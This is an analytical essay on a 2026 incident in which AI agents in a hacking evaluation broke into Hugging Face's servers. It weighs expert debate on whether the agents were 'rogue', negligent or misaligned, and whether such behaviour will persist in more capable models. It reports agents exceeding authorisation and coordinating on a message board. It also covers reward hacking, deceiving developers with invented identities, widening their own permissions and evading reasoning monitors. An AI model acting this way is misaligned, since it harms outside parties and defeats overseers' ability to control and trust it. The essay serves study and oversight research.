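Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that this was a familiar kind of reward hacking by systems built to find exploits: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Hobbhahn gave more weight to the fact that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful, although the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this. Hobbhahn suspects that the behaviour comes from training and is hard to remove, whereas Mitchell attributes it to the assignment. The runs in which agents abandoned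 a legitimate route support Hobbhahn's view, but they were also hacking tests, so they don't rule out Mitchell's explanation.

### The dispute over "rogue"

Much of the public argument about motive has been about the word "rogue". Scientific American noted in its report on the July attack that the word suggests an agent rebelled or became malicious. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that the models "didn't develop their own agenda" and compared the episode to asking a dog to fetch a ball. He blames the people who rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the security controls and underestimated the model.

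The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches the same conclusion by considering the agent's parts separately. A language model only produces text. A control program around it, called a harness, prompts the model for a plan and then carries out the steps. In his account, the model produced a quirky but rational plan, the harness executed it, and OpenAI was sloppy. He calls malicious intent a "nonsensical notion" for systems with a static architecture. Newport has good grounds for rejecting malice, but a system that doesn't change can still steer consistently towards a result, as a chess program does. His point that these systems exist to hack also doesn't address METR's later finding that agents recognised this particular target as off limits.

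Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), objects to the word “rogue” as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. He still takes the incidents seriously. The article covers researchers' growing calls for a slowdown and describes OpenAI agents that, for reasons nobody has established, took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and posed as its administrator.

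Other writers use the word "rogue" without implying malice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) applies it because the agents reached Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) liken the attack to a science experiment that escaped the lab.

In *Going rogue*, Olle Haggstrom accepts nearly all of Buckley's factual claims but calls his framing "deeply misleading". He argues that the paperclip maximiser never replaces its objective with one of its own either, so "didn't go rogue" would also describe a machine that is turning everyone into paperclips, and the phrase therefore doesn't imply that there is nothing to worry about. Alexander makes the same argument. Common Dreams quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute as saying that the attack happened "because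 the model wanted to do well on an exam", and treats this as the reason for alarm.

Haggstrom and Alexander do show that a system can be dangerous without malice. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines whatever the agents' motives were. In one respect, the July case is worse than the paperclip thought experiment. The paperclip company mistakenly left human welfare out of its instruction, whereas OpenAI had told its agents which weakness to use and they looked for ways around that restriction.

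The analogy does not settle whether an agent would pursue its goal without limit. The paperclip machine destroys everything because more paperclips are always better and nothing else counts. A test has a top mark, and an agent that has secured it may have no further use for other people's servers. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even a system with a finite goal can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has some reason to check again and to gather more resources for checking.

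One agent in July faced a small version of that choice. It was more than 90% confident that the computed flag was right and considered a further trick in case it was wrong. It dropped the idea because it estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%. A more capable agent with safer options might have gone ahead.

Shortly after the attack, Alexander asked whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way, and whether they would have resisted being switched off. The evidence on manipulation is now mixed. One agent vetoed it on the July message board, but the Mythos 5 agent used invented identities. The paperclip machine would have had no reason to veto manipulation. The July record contains little evidence about resistance, because most of the important agents stopped without warning when their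 runs ended.

In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) prefer to compare AI agents to the genies of folklore and the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he intended. They cite an agent that found someone a place in a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant, which avoids having to settle the question of motive first. The comparison fits the gym booking well but the July attack less well, because a genie keeps to the wording of a wish, while the agents in that attack broke the wording of their instructions.

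### Apes, scheming and missing controls

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, extends the complaint about "rogue" to "deceptive" and "scheming". In an article for Tech Policy Press, summarised by The Indian Express, he argues that such words imply intentions that the behaviour may not establish. His essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, applies this to the events of July. The phrase "1,200 agents" suggests that 1,200 minds reached an agreement, but nearly all of them were copies of one model. Each copy is another chance to catch a mistake or to repeat it. This affects how to read METR's figures, because 97 agents with the same interest can't be counted as 97 independent pieces of evidence.

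Salvaggio also thinks the word shifts blame away from the people who removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks and failed to watch. He overstates the case when he writes that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms. METR understood that neither model was helpful-only, and at least one agent declined to join the attack.

A year before the attack, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic case in *Lessons from a Chimp* against the evidence for "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They worked at the same UK institute that later reported the Mythos 5 incident. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which enthralled researchers. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange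 with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's famous sixteen-word "sentence" was a repeated plea for an orange. Funding for ape language research disappeared after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues find four weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdote, missing control conditions, unclear theory and unwarranted talk of models' mental states. In a well-known study of "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), researchers instructed models to give wrong answers and the models complied, which may show only that models follow instructions. In other tests, researchers tell a model both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if a model wavered in the same way between recommending two desserts.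 Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

Some of these criticisms are weaker when applied to the July attack. Nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into stealing from Hugging Face, and METR supplied counts as well as anecdotes. Others still apply, because METR could publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and such reasoning may leave out what drove a decision. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models that had relied on a hint mentioned it in only 20 to 30% of cases.

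The attack also lacks a control condition. To supply one, investigators would need to run the same model on solvable tasks, on tasks without a score, and on impossible tasks with an easy way to report the problem. If the break-outs disappeared in those conditions, the assignment would be the likely cause. If they persisted, training would be the more likely cause. METR could not run this comparison on the research model, which is locked away, and OpenAI says its own researchers cannot use it either.

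## Whether a failure in a test carries over to ordinary use

The argument's third claim is that the tendency is not a product of the test. Training may well have given OpenAI's July agents a drive to score well, but that drive might lead to break-ins only under conditions that no customer ever creates. One way to check is to see which of the test's unusual features also occur in training or everyday work.

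### The conditions of the July test

OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, which explains much of the form their misconduct took. METR points out that tasks about flaws in existing software prompt agents to consider downloading other versions of it or looking up attack instructions online. This led them to the package store through which they escaped. An agent planning a holiday would not have this reason to use the package store.

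But agents had already behaved in similar ways in May, while OpenAI was training them on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The agent that tried to force its way onto the internet on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. On 13 May an agent that did have permission to use the web searched Hugging Face for a missing protein database file, using an access key that one of the site's users had left exposed. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social network and make its "updated" time show a particular date. The interface had no control for setting the time, so the agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, for which it received a reward.

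The hacking tasks were also often impossible, and this clearly mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed on the message board, so relative to their number they came up far more often than the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

This would be a strong reason to discount the July attack if people only gave agents tasks that could be done, but they also give them tasks that can't. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Ordinary work has similar problems, since links go dead and people forget to attach files. A human assistant who can't open a file usually writes back to say so. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which suggests that its earlier training did too little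 of this.

The amount of work the agents could do was more unusual. OpenAI gave some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer, and the agents that reasoned most were the most likely to end up on the message board. It also ran tens of thousands of agents at once with access to the same store. This weakens the inference to present-day use, in which a customer might run one agent for half an hour. The difference may not last, because OpenAI considers persistent work over long periods crucial for complex tasks and trains its models for it.

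The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code. An agent working alone would not have received that message. However, agents in ordinary use constantly read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and some of OpenAI's products let agents delegate work to one another. A model that mistakes a message from an unknown sender for permission could act without authorisation in any of these settings.

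### A flawed exam

Some critics blame how ExploitGym is scored. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes David Spies, who examined the benchmark and considers it badly designed. He says its developers knew that their puzzles had unintended solutions, but instead of removing these they added an AI judge to decide afterwards whether an agent had used the intended one. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, adds that an agent that finds two solutions has to guess which one the judge will accept, so stealing the answer key becomes the safer choice.

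Alexander is probably wrong about the guessing, at least for the July runs, because the instructions named the weakness each agent had to use, as Spies's own description of the benchmark implies. OpenAI's version had no such judge anyway.

Alexander's larger worry has held up better. He argues that if the tasks used in training have similar flaws, a model learns that cheating succeeds where honest work fails. OpenAI later found an example in its own training records. It had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could have worked out the library's behaviour step by step by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs. Instead, it exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original and copied it into its submission. It received a high reward, so the training reinforced the cheating.

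Graders shape the models that customers use, even though customers do not run graders on their agents. Habits learned from a grader can persist in a finished product, as the calculator quirk in GPT-5.1 did. That quirk was harmless, and a habit of breaking into servers might not persist as easily, because developers work much harder to remove such habits.

### What the missing safeguards explain

The best evidence that the July behaviour would not carry over comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the attack. It tested how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym tasks. When the model runs with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products, the rate "can drop over 100x" compared with the plainer set-up used for research models. OpenAI also ran its reviewing model over some of the July transcripts and found that the model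 would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

These results are preliminary, and the word "can" suggests that the hundredfold drop is the best case. OpenAI does not say which model it tested, and it stopped all use of the July research model on 25 July. The size of the drop is surprising, because many July agents had understood an explicit restriction and overridden it. OpenAI changed the surrounding software and the instructions together, so the experiment can't show whether the model obeyed a better-worded rule or had fewer chances to break one.

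A hundredfold drop is also less reassuring when many agents are running. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the safeguards cut the chance of a serious violation from one run in ten to one in a thousand. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which is about 63% for a thousand runs and more than 99.9% for ten thousand. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so this is only a rough guide. Everyday tasks would presumably also tempt a model less than a hacking exam does. But in July it took only one agent to start the main message board.

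Some people who think tests without safeguards are still informative point out that safeguards may also be missing outside the test. Beth Barnes of METR, also quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for testing models that rarely refuse. Such tests are the way to learn what a model could do at its most dangerous, and a company that wanted to avoid trouble could skip them. Alexander notes in the same post that a developer cannot impose guardrails on a model once anyone can download its weights. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and it warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

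This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the July attack is irrelevant to danger in the real world. It is weaker support for the third claim, because a criminal who removes a model's filters and uses it to attack a company still controls it. The argument about loss of control concerns cases where safeguards are absent or fail while an agent is doing legitimate work. Such cases are not rare at AI companies. OpenAI says that its research workloads, including training, often lack the safeguards it puts on its products. A failure without filters is therefore much stronger evidence about risks inside the laboratory, where the newest models spend their first months, than about risks from a customer's chatbot.

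The lack of live monitoring helps to explain why the attack went on for days, but probably not why it began, since the agents rarely reasoned about people watching them. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, so the same behaviour was more likely to be noticed there. Even so, OpenAI discovered how much the cheating had increased during training only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

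### Negligence or misalignment

In a September 2026 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how two communities interpreted these incidents. Most cybersecurity practitioners, they write, blame companies for not taking basic precautions and see no new milestone in what the agents did. Most people in AI safety see a crisis of alignment, the effort to make a model's aims and conduct match what its developers want. These people expect the problem to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

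There is plenty of evidence for negligence. Staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access weeks before the attack, but testing continued. Newport cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" after early tests showed that it lacked the right safeguards. Some of its staff were reportedly "unsurprised" when one happened. According to the same report, OpenAI had adopted "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic. Newport treats this as evidence of carelessness, but it supports the other diagnosis equally well, because if aggressive training was part of the carelessness, then the carelessness affected the model as well as the barriers around it.

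On the alignment side, the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough if models keep improving. He says developers have to fix the training that produces the behaviour, but do not know how. When OpenAI revealed in August that the earliest episodes had happened while it was training a new model, Willison suspected that this was the key to what had gone wrong.

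A third group blames OpenAI in particular. Alexander quotes Fiora Starlight, who believes that OpenAI gives its models too many training tasks and too much pressure to perform while neglecting their values, and that Anthropic does this less. Alexander reports that most people consider the companies about equally reckless. The break-ins by Anthropic's own models are a strong reason not to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

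Of the two main diagnoses, negligence explains why the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, and misalignment explains why they tried. OpenAI's account is consistent with both. OpenAI lists four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It also admits to gaps in its safeguards and in its response to early warnings.

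OpenAI nevertheless calls the attack an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. But OpenAI also found each of these conditions in training. Some training tasks were impossible by accident, OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist, and agents had sometimes improvised ways to pass notes. Whether the July attack was an outlier therefore depends on how often these conditions occur together, and OpenAI has given no figure for that.

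OpenAI's account of the training is also hard to check, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would address the causes. Still, a company defending itself would gain little by inventing evidence that its training had rewarded cheating.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

Narayanan and Kapoor try to combine the two diagnoses. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI failed to protect itself adequately, and they hold that known methods, or ordinary standards of organisational governance, would have prevented the attack. They also see the incidents mainly as a security issue. But they reject the view that companies need only apply thirty-year-old security methods to a new kind of program. They think controlling AI agents from outside is an unsolved problem that will get harder as the agents become more capable.

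They share the safety researchers' sense of urgency but think the next effort should go into external control, which they consider likely to achieve more than further work on alignment. They also object to treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself. They argue that one should identify the particular harms it could do, and that the urgent one at present is hacking, which has properties that let agents carry it out on their own.

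They admit several mistakes in the essay that gave their site its name. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before it is widely deployed, and they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so underestimated how fast models could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

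The first of these admissions matters most for the third claim. A tendency that appears only inside AI companies can still hurt people outside them. In July, the victim was a real company, and the model was one that OpenAI never meant to sell. Asking whether a test failure carries over to ordinary use leaves out cases like this, because it assumes that the danger begins with release.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that other parts of their framework have held up, including their argument for continuity. They point out that the misconduct of "rogue" agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is a fair description of what happened in July. Their synthesis does less to settle whether the tendency itself extends beyond tests, because known controls could have stopped the attack whichever diagnosis is right.

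### Whether the models had been aligned at all

Soon after the attack, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disputed the argument, which many people he knew were making, that it proved current alignment techniques do not work. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no alignment training. If so, the behavior of those models could not show that such training fails. He did not claim that the training would have prevented the attack, since released models also cheat in various ways. He was concerned that people worried about misalignment would claim too much and look foolish later.

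Alexander called this a useful reminder but also a guess. By then, OpenAI had said only that it had switched off the filters that block hacking requests, which is separate from how it trained the models.

The August reports settled part of the question. METR understood that the research model was not helpful-only, which rules out the most extreme version of Shlegeris's suspicion, that OpenAI had trained the model to comply with anything. That doesn't show how much alignment training the model had received, and OpenAI removed some details of the training from METR's report as trade secrets. OpenAI's plans give Shlegeris's suspicion some support. The company intends to apply existing alignment techniques more widely in its training runs and to test the alignment of models it uses only internally, which would hardly be necessary if it had been doing both thoroughly.

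At least one of the models that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a public product, so it must have had whatever training OpenAI considers sufficient for release. About 5% of the agents ran on it, with its external filters off. One of these agents reproduced an attack that gave it control of a Hugging Face server, then tried to extend its access and was refused. Another copied private data into a public dataset. METR writes that the model cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted.

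The 5% is a share of the participants, however, and nobody can work out what share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack without knowing how many OpenAI launched. The research model's agents had also set up the board and opened most of the routes. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents' participation shows that a released model can join an attack already in progress, but not that it would start one. Shlegeris was right that the attack could not prove alignment training useless, but it is some evidence that a commercial model's training is not always enough once the other protections are gone.

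Barnes also praises OpenAI for not training its models against their own written reasoning, which would be tempting after an incident like this. A model punished for bad thoughts may learn to stop writing them down but still act on them. Its test results would then look better even though its conduct in ordinary use had not improved.

### Cases outside evaluations

Cases of misconduct outside evaluations are the most useful evidence here, because test conditions could not have caused them. Most of the detailed ones come from OpenAI's training runs. In the cases of the spreadsheet, the protein file and the mock social network, the agents had not been assigned to hack anything, but each task was impossible by the means provided. In the software library case, the agent had a working method for studying the library but still broke into the place where it was stored, so neither a hacking assignment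 nor an impossible task can explain the break-in. Agents in the UK institute's runs also overstepped their limits when they could have finished the task properly, but those runs were hacking tests.

OpenAI also measured how often such conduct occurred during training. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. This is consistent with training strengthening an existing habit, and hard to reconcile with the view that the behaviour began in ExploitGym.

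The training cases are strong evidence that the tendency did not begin with the July test, but only moderate evidence about what a customer should expect. OpenAI searched millions of records with monitors it had tuned, with hindsight, to find this kind of behaviour, so a handful of striking examples is little evidence of how common it is. OpenAI describes improvised communication in training as rare, and most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Training, like a test, also has a grader and lacks the product safeguards.

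There is less evidence from actual use. thezvi recalls that OpenAI, shortly before it disclosed the July attack, had reported alignment problems in a model it was already using internally, the one that disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This appears to be the model that posted to the public code-sharing site GitHub against its instructions. Because the model was in use within the company, the failure cannot be blamed on a badly designed test. A forbidden post is much less serious than a break-in, but it is the same kind of failure, in which an agent acts somewhere its instructions do not allow.

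The software library is the strongest single case against the view that only the test was at fault, because neither of the two most common excuses applies to it. The GitHub episode is closer to ordinary use, but the conduct was far less serious. In neither case did an agent with a full set of product safeguards break into an outsider's systems while doing routine work for a customer. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction gives some reason to expect such a break-in to be much rarer than what happened in July.

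## Whether more capable systems will fail in the same way

Newer models have already replaced the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack's relevance to future systems depends on the fourth claim, that the tendency will persist or worsen as systems become more capable. This claim has three premises: AI systems will keep becoming more capable, developers will fail to train them out of crossing limits, and the systems' aims in crossing limits will widen from finishing a task to gaining power. OpenAI has released two new versions of its leading model since July, which provide some evidence on the first two premises, but the third is still mostly theoretical.

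### Growing ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, had broken it in all twelve attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that took part in the July attack, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

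Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons why this does not prove that the models could break into any well-defended company. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions matter less when comparing generations of models, because Sol failed on the same network.

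Progress is more uneven outside this test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reviews OpenAI's safety report on the November model and finds very little progress in biology since September, if the results are accurate. One outside evaluator, however, found large improvements. Thezvi also notes that the testing firm Irregular measured no gain in hacking. Still, the fourth claim requires only that future systems be more capable than present ones, which few people on either side doubt.

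### Conflicting results for Astra

AISI's most alarming comparison between models comes from September. It placed agents in simulations of difficult hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. AISI tested whether an agent would attempt a supply-chain attack on a target outside the test, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use.

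Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. The filters that normally block such activity were off.

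A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to carry it through:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Astra is a much better hacker than its predecessor, so it would complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to attack. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% therefore doesn't measure a change in inclination. But AISI says Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

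Older results fit the idea that more capable models cheat about as often as earlier ones but can do more when they cheat. In July AISI published rates of ordinary cheating on its hacking tests, such as taking a forbidden shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows no trend across the three generations. Two Anthropic models had somewhat lower rates, 9.1% and 7.8%. These figures include only the cheating that AISI caught, though AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no case it missed.

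More encouragingly, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply then told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The July agent similarly treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

Clearer instructions cut the rate of attacks about thirtyfold in AISI's testing. AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access and 2 in 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The first rate, 12%, is well below 29.2%, but both figures describe the same model, so the difference is not a trend. The 12% and 29.2% figures may also use different definitions of an attack.

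OpenAI's own tests suggest otherwise. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer, a "honeypot", in a nearby part of the test system that agents had no permission to attack. This closely imitates the temptation that arose in July. Sol attacked the honeypot more than half the time, while Astra never did. The table shows this result alongside others for the same two models.

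| Conduct measured | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a supply-chain attack outside the test | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacks the honeypot during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access error in office work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office software, with the default policy on asking for approval | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
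| Draws a flag for serious misconduct in simulated coding work inside OpenAI | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI says that it did not design training exercises to resemble the honeypot test, and that it created the test on warnings only after Astra's training had ended. If so, the model did not just memorise the right answers, and its training against cheating carried over to somewhat new situations. This is evidence against the premise that developers cannot train models out of cheating.

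But Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the honeypot set-up is contrived and that the model reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it found in Astra are not substantial evidence either way.

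OpenAI tried to allow for this in the coding simulation by leaving out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Leaving out those tasks helps, but it can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't write down. Test awareness also complicates AISI's 29.2% result, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and was sometimes right about the flaws it noticed. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI replies that models from another developer have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before overstepping their limits, so a model that believes its target is fake may still attack a real one.

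Both sets of results may be right. OpenAI had studied the July attack closely and knew what kind of failure to look for, whereas AISI looked for a newer kind of misconduct, based on attacks that models had recently made on real software projects. If so, developers can reduce a failure once they understand it, but more capable models fail in new ways. AISI says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is "an urgent and open technical question."

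### The model that OpenAI held back

The improvement from Sol to Astra did not continue into the next version. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

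This episode shows that AI systems do not automatically get better at staying within limits as they become more capable, even at a company that had spent two months under intense scrutiny over this problem. It also shows that OpenAI could detect the problem and was willing to delay a product because of it. Both optimists and pessimists can fairly cite the episode.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So one of the two weaknesses that kept GPT-6.1 from release persisted in some form. Since July, OpenAI's models have improved greatly, slipped, and then returned to roughly the level before the slip. This record covers a few months at a single company. It refutes the view that behavior must get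 worse with each generation, but it gives no reason to think the problem is nearly solved.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra's written reasoning is shorter and less likely to contain incriminating information.

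Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions with odd instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

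A model that can hide something on request could in principle do so for its own purposes. In a few cases Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew a monitor was present, which Sol had not done. But most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, so it concerns ability more than inclination. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent text. A specialised monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught almost all sabotage. One exception was a run in which Astra, following instructions, routed work to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change as a permitted test.

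OpenAI does not know why control over reasoning rose. The increase happened during reinforcement learning, and the company is fairly confident that it was not directly rewarding or punishing the reasoning to any significant degree. Beth Barnes had praised that restraint after the July attack, but it seems not to have been enough to keep the reasoning informative. In September, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways of demonstrating good conduct. The November model was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations.

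Test results are therefore becoming weaker evidence about the premise of persistence, even as they improve. Observed misconduct could fall because a model behaves better or because testers detect less of what it does, and both probably contributed to Astra's results. Tests that don't depend on reading Astra's reasoning, such as checking whether it touched the honeypot, suggest that much of the improvement is real, at least under test conditions.

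### From finishing a task to gaining power

Even persistent cheating would not be an attempt to take control. The July agents collected passwords and servers because these seemed useful for passing an exam. The argument that such behavior could lead to something worse usually relies on instrumental convergence, which implies that an agent could seek much more power without acquiring a new final goal. An agent has far more reason to accumulate resources for a task that lasts a year than for one that lasts half an hour.

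A small example from OpenAI's simulated coding work shows how this might begin. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code and submit the fixes. Astra switched on every action available to the helper across three connected systems and turned off the requirement to approve each one, which gave the helper far more power than its job required. The simplest explanation is convenience, but an agent that routinely takes broad permissions in case they are useful would gain power without planning to.

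The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how much of the thesis is true. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory to work out which choices an agent would tend to favour if its desires were drawn at random. He finds that the agent would lean towards options that leave less to chance, because the expected value of a gamble with many possible results is an average of many random numbers and so is seldom the highest. It would also lean towards keeping its desires unchanged, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

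The preference for keeping options open is also the core of the best-known mathematical results, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A simplified version is easy to derive. Suppose that being switched off leads to one final outcome, while staying on leaves $k$ other outcomes within reach. If the agent's goal assigns each of the $k+1$ outcomes a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so

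$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

If a running system can reach nine outcomes, 90% of goals favour avoiding shutdown. But this result depends on counting "switched off" as a single outcome. The world could go on in many different ways after a machine stops, and an agent might care which. If shutdown leads to as many distinct futures as staying on does, the bias against shutdown disappears.

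David Thorstad, another philosopher, disputes the step from theorems like these to catastrophe in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. He argues that power may well be useful for many goals, but it does not follow that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An ambitious employee also benefits from more money and influence, but usually does not go as far as trying to overthrow the government. Turner's theorems also concern agents that choose perfectly for a given goal, and Turner has since warned against using them to predict what trained systems will do.

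Defenders have two replies. The first improves the mathematics. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, researchers at Google DeepMind, consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The second reply is that the argument no longer has to rely on random goals, because the July agents showed what kind of goal training produces. A drive to score well led them to take administrator control of servers, and that remains true however many other goals would have led to the same behavior.

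The second reply is a good answer to Gallow, whose random agent was not meant to represent a trained model. It is a weaker answer to Thorstad, because the agents took what seemed useful for the exam and some volunteered to crash their own runs, which a general drive for self-preservation would be unlikely to produce. Whether longer tasks and greater abilities would change this is an empirical question.

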